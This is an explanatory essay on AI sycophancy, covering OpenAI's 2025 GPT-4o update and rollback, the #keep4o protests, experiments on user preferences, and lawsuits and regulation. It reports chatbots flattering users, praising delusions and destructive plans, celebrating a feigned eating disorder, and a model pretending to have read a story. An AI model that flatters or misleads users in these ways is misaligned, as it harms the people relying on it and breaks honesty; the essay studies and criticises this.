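OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was behaving badly. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

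VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of ChatGPT praising almost any idea, including delusions and destructive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating the hunger. Such reports show that users recognised the behaviour, but they don't show what users thought had caused it.

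One complainant on OpenAI's community forum did suggest a values explanation. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, the writer objected to "absurd, unearned praise" and rejected the company's claim to have improved the model's personality: "That's not refinement. That's manipulation." In keeping with that explanation, the writer wanted to know how the model differed from day to day and complained that nobody was accountable.

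Others saw a technical fault. Willison (2025), a software developer rather than a lay user, compared OpenAI's fuller explanation to a good report on a service outage, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug".

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Willison thought this post relatively thin, and *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* called it "paper thin". Three days later, OpenAI gave much more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The GPT‑4o update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

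According to the same post, OpenAI's standard tests looked good before it released the update, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the users' approval, and it went with the users.

Dana and Piotr could both find support in this account. The missing test was a failure of competence by the company, not the model. But OpenAI also let users' approval outweigh a warning from its own experts. That is close to what Piotr suspects, though the company describes it as the wrong call and not a commercial choice. The release falls somewhere between an accident and a decision, because OpenAI says it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" but had not measured it in this update.

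Users gave OpenAI conflicting feedback. Their ratings and the small trial favoured the update, but their complaints after the release condemned it. The complaints may have come from a minority. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even if 99% of them were content, five million were not. People may also have enjoyed the praise at first and grown suspicious when ChatGPT praised everything. OpenAI's posts don't include the figures needed to tell these explanations apart.

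The company promised changes that match most of what Piotr might ask for:

- It would give more weight to long-term user satisfaction.
- It would test for sycophancy before each release, and hold back a model that behaved badly even if trial users liked it.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.
- It would let users choose from several default personalities and correct the model's behaviour during a conversation.

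The first promise changes the aim less than it seems to, because a chatbot could keep people satisfied for years by agreeing with them, particularly on questions where they never find out they were wrong. The second promise is stronger because it lets testers overrule users' approval.

### The protests for GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 for most users. Users began protesting within hours, and within days the company restored GPT-4o as an option. OpenAI had withdrawn the version whose flattery users complained about in April more than three months before the protests. The people who protested in August were also not necessarily those who had complained earlier, so the protests don't show that users wanted the flattery back.

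*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language #keep4o posts written on X between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. These categories don't cover why people thought GPT-5 was worse.

The posts contain both explanations. Some users found GPT-5 less creative and less reliable on complex tasks, which are complaints about competence. Another asked fellow protesters not to hate GPT-5, because "It's not its fault that OpenAI is greedy." That user blamed the company's values and excused the model. Another wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter", and added that plenty of smart people are unpleasant. This user accepted that GPT-5 might be smarter but objected to how it treated them, which is a complaint about what Mayer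 and colleagues call benevolence.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) notes that users called GPT-4o's successors "cold", "robotic" and "soulless", and suggests that the protests can be understood as grief over a lost attachment, not a rational judgement about lost ability. This explanation fits many of the posts Lai quotes, but it leaves out the people whose work had suffered. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new models, paraphrases a complaint from someone who used ChatGPT to critique fiction. The user said GPT-4o had picked up irony and symbolism without being asked, while GPT-5 hallucinated twice in one session and then pretended to have read the story. The hallucinations suggest a lack of ability, but "pretended" hints at bad faith.

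Users who complained about competence didn't always ask for a better model. In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), one English-language commenter said that the new version struggled with reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself, and asked for the earlier model as an option. A Japanese user who had lost "a friend of my heart" asked for the same thing. Counting only the demands would not distinguish the user who had lost a capable tool from the one who had lost a companion.

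Many protesters also objected to how OpenAI had made the change. "We paid for model choices," one wrote, "not a single forced funnel." Lai used word lists to test whether losing a choice turned private disappointment into a claim about rights. Of the 31 posts with strongly coercive words such as "forced" or "imposed", 51.6% also used the language of rights, consent or fair treatment, compared with 14.9% of posts with little or no language about lost choice. Lai found no similar pattern for grief and attachment. Lai treats the result as suggestive because 31 posts is a very small sample and calling a change forced already implies a lack of consent.

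The protest lasted well beyond August. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and used GPT-4o mini to sort them. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement (a post could have two reasons). The style and quality category covers both empathy and the ability to understand context, so it doesn't show whether people missed a kinder model or a more capable one. The posts came from only 6,270 accounts, and people who were happy with GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag.

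OpenAI restored GPT-4o but did not give users full control over it. In late September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. One Reddit user complained, in the researchers' paraphrase, that the system ignored their choice of model. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February, when the protest peaked. Developers could still use a fixed version from November 2024, but by the time Wu wrote, OpenAI had not released a fixed copy of the later version that ChatGPT users had known.

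OpenAI and the protesters trying to save GPT-4o disagreed about whether some of the changes were improvements. OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among the advantages of GPT-5, while many protesters regarded their reliance on GPT-4o as a benefit. Wu reports that in November 2025 an OpenAI employee publicly called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. "Aligned" here means that a model's aims match what people would want them to be, so the employee was explaining the model's failure as one of values.

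### What people say they want and what they choose

Naveed and Fain report that truthfulness is among the qualities people name most often when asked what they want from AI. *Designed to Agree* describes a Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) study whose respondents wanted chatbots to challenge and correct them more. Experimental results differ from these stated preferences.

In a 2026 article in *Computers in Human Behavior*, Hall and Hart asked whether AI itself makes people think less carefully, or whether people's liking for approval has made AI so agreeable. Lee (2026) describes their experiment in a Korean article, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose AI that plays along"). Each of the 438 participants picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular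 model with its default behaviour.

People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more willing to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one on enjoyment and on how much thought people put in.

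Hall and Hart interpret the longer replies as a sign of mental effort, but people may have spent some of that effort defending themselves, since they have more to write when somebody disagrees with them. The experiment also measured whether people felt they had learned, not whether they made better decisions afterward. Each person used only one chatbot, so nobody chose between them.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 participants had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was picked by 54.6%, compared with about 33% if choices had been random. Those who picked it were especially likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely than other participants to say it had given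 the most useful advice.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found a limit to the strong desire for agreement that these results suggest. Participants used a chatbot without knowing its model or instructions, then said whether they would prefer the same one or another for a future task. If anything, they liked a more sycophantic version slightly less than the ordinary one. They also chose GPT-5.2 over GPT-4o by 5.6 percentage points and found it a little more useful and enjoyable. Unlike the #keep4o protesters, they didn't know which model they were judging and had no long history with GPT-4o to lose.

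The experiments are compatible if ordinary chatbots already agree with users about as much as most people like. Users would then resist a more critical chatbot without wanting a more flattering one. Hall and Hart's results for the default chatbot fit this account, as do the ratings that Naveed and Fain collected. The choices that companies and researchers use as training data fit it too. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of these choices and found that preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and preferences for validation were often largest where agreement was appropriate.

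A company could therefore reduce sycophancy without building a better model, but some customers might like the result less. Lee describes a test of eight models in 1,280 conversations with simulated users who held delusional beliefs. Telling the models not to reinforce a belief just to please the user reduced replies that affirmed a delusion by 73.8%. Because the users were simulated, the test doesn't show how people would respond to the more critical replies. They might respond badly on social issues. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026) describes University of Michigan research in which people turned against chatbots that disagreed with them.

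### Do users miss the flattery or want it anyway?

One explanation for the gap is that people sincerely want honesty but mistake agreeable chatbots for honest ones. The debugging experiment by Bo and colleagues supports this, since most students failed to notice that one chatbot was sycophantic. The April update also fits if the trial users saw too little of it to realise that it praised everything. If this explanation is right, people would choose differently if they could tell that a chatbot was sycophantic.

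The other account is that people recognise the flattery and like it. *'I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits'* (Caddy, 2026) quotes a user who does both. Recognising flattery doesn't always change which reply people choose. In Shi and colleagues' interviews, people preferred the flattering reply in about a third of the cases where they had recognised it as manipulative, though not in the other two-thirds.

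The experiment with three chatbots falls between the two accounts. People who chose the sycophantic chatbot did not generally think it gave the most useful advice, so it seems that many wanted something other than advice. But they may not have realised that it would have agreed with anyone. It is reasonable to want to feel understood in a conversation, and the same person can want a blunt assessment of a business plan the next day, a difference that the general question "What do you want from AI?" does not capture.

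A registered trial could separate the two accounts more clearly. Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, planned to ask 800 American adults 40 multiple-choice questions, either on English and mathematics or on facts about social and political groups. After each of 30 questions, participants would see an AI's answer and rate it from 0 to 5 stars. They would learn that their ratings will influence the kind of answers an AI assistant gives them, so they would have a reason to rate honestly.

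Agreement and accuracy are hard to separate in ordinary use, because a chatbot and a user who are both often right will often agree. Caprini and colleagues deal with this by setting the chances of each reply in advance. They assign each participant to one of two versions.

| Participant's answer | AI's reply | High-agreement version | Low-agreement version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Agrees | 75% | 75% |
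| Right | Gives a wrong answer | 25% | 25% |
| Wrong | Agrees | 45% | 25% |
| Wrong | Gives the right answer | 44% | 47% |
| Wrong | Gives a different wrong answer | 11% | 28% |

Suppose a participant gets 60 questions out of 100 right. The high-agreement version would agree with 63 of the participant's answers (45 right and 18 wrong), and the low-agreement version would agree with 55. Their accuracy would be almost the same, at about 63 and 64 correct answers respectively, but all the extra agreement would be with wrong answers.

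The study tests the two accounts by telling half the participants the correct answer before they rate the AI's reply and the other half afterwards. If only those who don't yet know the answer give high ratings to wrong replies that agree with them, they are failing to recognise the problem. If those who already know the answer do so too, they want agreement for its own sake.

Caprini and colleagues plan to compare wrong answers that agree with the participant to wrong answers that disagree, but this comparison needs care. Some of the disagreeing answers will contradict participants who were right, and those people will have an extra reason to rate the AI badly once they learn the truth. Looking only at questions that participants got wrong would remove this problem, because the AI would then either repeat their mistake or make a different one.

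The registration dates from May 2026 and contains no results. It gives the size of the smallest effect in a pilot, a fairly large 0.62 standard deviations, but not the effect's direction.

The results would help a company decide how to use its customers' ratings. If knowing the truth makes people mark down false agreement, a company could ask for ratings later, once users know how the advice turned out. Dana would have given the chatbot a thumbs-up on the first day and probably a thumbs-down a week later. If people reward agreement even when they know it was wrong, waiting won't help, and the company would have to put accuracy ahead of what its customers like.

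## Do these explanations lead to pressure for regulation?

No published study appears to have tested whether people who blame sycophancy on a company's aims want different rules from people who blame it on a technical limit. Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but most of the pressure for action on sycophancy comes from officials, lawyers, campaigners and researchers. Several states have cited sycophancy in lawsuits against OpenAI. Some of the people pressing for action describe it as both an accident and a form of manipulation.

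### From an explanation to a rule

Suppose a pollster asks Dana and Piotr what the government should do about chatbots that praise bad business plans. Dana thinks the chatbot couldn't have spotted the £2 loss, so a law against flattery would seem pointless to her. She has more reason to favour independent tests, a warning about financial advice, or waiting for the technology to improve. Piotr has more reason to want limits on what companies reward in training, or penalties large enough to make flattery unprofitable.

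Either of them could reach a different position. Dana may think that a company selling advice it can't competently give should pay for its customers' losses, so she may want it held liable without suspecting bad motives. Piotr may want independent tests too, because he wouldn't take the company's word for anything. He may also distrust the government even more than the company and want no new law.

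### Evidence on trust and blame

The closest evidence concerns trust. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. Support for restrictions was lower among people who trusted AI companies or AI systems more, and higher among those who trusted the government more. People who saw greater risks tended to favour both softer measures, such as slowing development, and stronger ones, such as bans.

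Piotr distrusts the company, so this pattern suggests he would support regulation. But Dana might distrust it too, if she thinks it releases unfinished products, and the survey measured how much people trusted companies, not why. The comparison between soft and strong measures doesn't test the proposed path either, because Dana and Piotr should differ over the kind of rule they want, and a testing requirement can be as strict as a rule about training.

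Research on other industries is slightly more relevant. Bullock and colleagues cite Harring, who found that distrust of commercial actors increased support for punitive environmental policies. If people think about AI in the same way, Piotr should prefer fines to guidance. They also cite Heinrich and Witko, who found that presenting AI as a threat to jobs raised support for regulating it among people who knew more about technology. How researchers describe a problem can therefore change which policies people support, but nobody seems to have tested this with two explanations of the same AI failure.

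Experiments on blame have not measured people's views on policy. In the first experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They gave the AI an average blame rating of 78.4 and the user 45. When explaining their ratings, 20% mentioned the AI's autonomy and only 6% mentioned its capability. Participants had little reason to see a failure of competence, because the AI succeeded in making money. The story also included no company for them to blame.

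Blaming the model creates a further difficulty, since nobody can sue a model. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes an experiment in which mock jurors first judge whether the victim, the user, the AI system and whoever deployed it each bear any fault. The jurors then learn that the AI system is not a legal person, and they must divide the fault among the other three. Someone who thinks "It wanted me to like it" is blaming the model, which would add to the pressure on companies only if that blame shifted to the company. The blame could just as well shift to the user, who asked for the advice.

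Researchers could test the whole path from explanation to support for regulation by giving half the respondents Dana's explanation of the praise for the candle plan and the other half Piotr's. Everyone would then divide 100 points among testing, warnings, rules on training, liability and no new law. The fixed total matters because the polls show that large majorities will support a safety measure when they don't have to give up anything for it.

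### What Americans think of AI companies

*Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a survey of 51,993 Americans that YouGov carried out in November and December 2025. Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how the technology should be built and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The federal government was trusted by 20% and independent experts by 43%. Most respondents (71%) supported government involvement in developing and regulating AI. Asked to pick the three things that would best ensure AI serves humanity, 47% chose holding companies legally liable for harm and 44% chose putting safety ahead of growth.

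Anthropic has a stake in the subject, but independent polls from autumn 2026 found similar results. In *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026), 66% supported more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans wanted more. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults want the US government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports distrust of big technology companies across party lines.

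None of this shows that most people share Piotr's explanation of sycophancy. The 15% figure comes from a question about who should make decisions. People could withhold their trust because they think companies are greedy or careless, or because nobody elected them. Distrust is also too common to distinguish people who share Dana's explanation from people who share Piotr's. If these explanations had no connection with trust, about 15% of each group would trust AI companies, and most people who think chatbots are merely incompetent would still distrust the companies.

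Americans also have other reasons to want regulation. The most common worry in Anthropic's survey was job loss, at 64%, and the published results include nothing about flattery. Many people may never have noticed flattery, since only 35% of the AI users in Elon University's survey said the AI agreed with them too much.

Trusting companies more doesn't always mean wanting less regulation, either. The roughly 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home trusted AI companies more than the general public did, yet 74% of them supported government involvement, compared with 71% overall. They also trusted the government more, which may have offset the effect that Bullock and colleagues found.

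*Designed to Agree*, the Collective Intelligence Project's international study, reports that 77% of respondents wished AI were better at offering alternative viewpoints and corrections. This is the nearest thing to a public demand about sycophancy, but these respondents were complaining about the product and may or may not want a law.

### The attorneys general's letter

On 9 December 2025, a group of attorneys general, the chief legal officers of American states and territories, wrote to AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists 42 signatories and 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The signatories use "delusional" to mean false or likely to mislead the user, so the term covers hallucination as well as a chatbot's claims to be human. They linked such outputs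 to several deaths and to hospital admissions for psychosis.

The letter contains both of the explanations that Dana and Piotr disagree about. The attorneys general call sycophantic and delusional outputs "dark patterns", and their examples of dark patterns include manipulating users to keep them coming back. But they also write that giving too much weight to users' ratings can make a model more sycophantic "in ways unintended by the developer". Both explanations could be true of a company that created the problem by accident, discovered it and didn't fix it.

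They cite companies' duties to warn users of risks, avoid marketing defective products, and refrain from unfair or deceptive practices. Their legal argument doesn't depend on whether sycophancy is a failure of competence or of values, because a company could sell a defective chatbot without wanting it to flatter anyone.

Their 16 demands are similarly mixed. Dana could support safety tests before release, recalls of dangerous models and a permanent on-screen warning. Piotr would be more interested in the demands that companies keep decisions about model safety separate from efforts to increase revenue, and that they judge employees and leaders partly on safety. The signatories also wanted companies to train the people who rate chatbots' answers to recognise sycophancy, which would help if those ratings cause it.

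The attorneys general cite the research by Sharma and colleagues and OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update as sources for their account of training. They also mention many complaints to their offices, but describe these as reports of disturbing conversations between chatbots and children. Judging from the letter, the public supplied evidence of harm but not the explanation.

### What the lawsuits allege

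A lawyer can treat a chatbot's flattery as a defect in the product, as evidence that the company misled people about its safety, or as a technique for keeping users engaged. Only the third argument depends on something like Piotr's explanation. If the company had promised dependable business advice, Dana could accuse it of deceiving her and still believe that the chatbot had done its best.

Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The attorneys general of five of them had signed the letter. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, for making unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states present sycophancy, along with the imitation of human emotion, as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users, increase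 engagement and build dependency. But they also complain of dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice and insufficient safety testing, which sound more like failures of competence.

The emphasis on engagement may come partly from earlier cases. Bernard and Hendrix compare the lawsuits to those against social media companies, and note that Meta reached a landmark settlement in August 2026. O'Brien (2026) reports in *AI is so sycophantic there’s a Reddit channel called ‘AITA’* that a Los Angeles jury had already found Meta and YouTube liable in March for harms to children. Lawyers have good reason to repeat an argument that has worked, whether or not it is the best explanation of why chatbots flatter people.

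Private lawsuits more often allege carelessness. The Japanese website 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう (roughly, "Let's remember who did what") summarises an Associated Press report on seven suits from November 2025, brought on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was too sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. Proving this would provide evidence of what the company knew and when, but disregarding a warning is different from setting out to flatter people. In October 2026, the litigation group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced further suits accusing OpenAI of negligence, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

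California followed in November with a lawsuit against OpenAI. The state's attorney general accused the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk, according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

### Federal inquiries and state laws

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has two separate inquiries. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to provide information about chatbots that act as companions, particularly for children. It asked how they "monetize user engagement", so it was at least considering a commercial motive. However, it made no allegation and said such inquiries have no specific law enforcement purpose. MLex (2026) reported in June that the study was still to come and that the agency's chairman favoured a cautious approach to enforcement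 at first.

The second inquiry concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts by OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which relays reports by CBS and ABC, says neither broadcaster specified the conduct under investigation.

Several US states have passed laws on companion chatbots. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes New York as the first state to regulate them, and California's SB 243 as the first law to require specific safety protocols. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, also lists Connecticut's SB 5 and notes that California's law lets individuals sue. Because these laws concern companions, they may not cover an assistant that praises a business plan. China's 2026 measures on human-like AI services address engagement more directly. According to *Designed to Agree*, they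 require providers to discourage addictive use and deal with emotional dependency.

| Action | Main allegation or aim | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general's letter | Possible defective products and deceptive practices, with sycophancy as a dark pattern | Deadline for companies' commitments passed in January |
| FTC study of companion chatbots | No allegation; asks about engagement and harm to children | Findings still awaited in June |
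| FTC investigation of AI companies | Possible unfair or deceptive acts | Confirmed on 30 September |
| Eight states' lawsuits | Deceptive safety claims, with sycophancy as evidence of design for engagement | Filed in October |
| California's lawsuit | Deceptive safety claims and public nuisance | Announced in November |
| Private lawsuits | Mainly negligence and wrongful death | Many combined in one California proceeding |
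| State laws on companion chatbots | Safety requirements for companion services | Passed in New York, California and Connecticut |

### Campaigners and researchers

In May 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, published *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a catalogue of manipulative chatbot design. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) sort its 37 patterns into five groups: exploiting data and memory, misleading people, prolonging engagement at the expense of autonomy, creating a false emotional connection, and pressing people to spend money. They list sycophancy under false emotional connection, describing it as a tendency to favour agreement over accuracy that can strengthen a user's bond with the chatbot. They list hallucination under misleading people, although they accept that it may be a technical problem.

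Joshi and colleagues count something as a dark pattern because of its effect on users, whether or not anyone intended it. They acknowledge that a model can produce such patterns without a designer choosing them, and that companies may fail to train them out, but argue that differences between platforms show that design choices matter. Those differences are better evidence of a company's responsibility than of its motive. If one company's chatbot flatters people more than another's, the first company could probably have done better, but it may never have intended the flattery.

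*Designed to Agree* draws on this catalogue but goes further, calling the reinforcement of users' beliefs "a retention strategy" in most commercial chatbots. The catalogue can't support that claim, because Joshi and colleagues reviewed research on manipulative design and worked out how it might apply to chatbots, which isn't evidence of companies' motives. They also caution that their definition is broader than the legal one, so a pattern on their list isn't necessarily unlawful.

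Cheng, Lee and colleagues, who found in experiments that a chatbot's approval increases users' trust, blame "perverse incentives", because the feature that causes harm also drives engagement. This is a values explanation, but it doesn't assume that anyone planned the result. O'Brien notes that their study proposes no specific solutions. Cheng's suggestions in interviews were for developers rather than lawmakers. Companies might have to retrain their models, Cheng suggested, or could tell chatbots to challenge users more, for instance by starting a reply with "Wait a minute".

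### What such rules could get wrong

A rule against sycophancy could penalise warmth that some users value, as the protests over GPT-4o suggest. The attorneys general include "validating doubts" in their definition of sycophancy, but someone who doubts whether a partner's behaviour is acceptable may be right, and may need to be told so. Joshi and colleagues accept that some users welcome emotional features. They recommend letting people customise these features and keeping simulated emotion off unless users turn it on. This would preserve choice, but the people most harmed by flattery might be among those who turn it on.

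In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) warns against moral panic. State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, and Ambrose fears a patchwork of laws that burdens companies without protecting children. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, which would keep useful tools available. But parental controls wouldn't help Dana and Piotr, and transparency would help only if they understood what the company disclosed.

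Warnings are an obvious compromise because they don't require changing the chatbot, and the attorneys general want one permanently on the screen. But the banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested did not detectably reduce a sycophantic chatbot's influence. A warning might still help a company defend itself in court, since the company could say it had told users about the risk.

Rules based on intent have a different weakness. A law that banned companies from designing chatbots to flatter might not cover OLMo 3, which picked up some of its tendency to give in to users from training examples that looked harmless. It could also lead a court to treat a side effect as a deliberate choice. Regulators could avoid both problems by testing behaviour, for example checking whether a chatbot's assessment of a business plan changes when the user claims to have written it. A chatbot could pass such a test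 and still respond kindly. But regulators would have to decide how much change to allow and keep some test questions secret so that companies couldn't train their models to pass.
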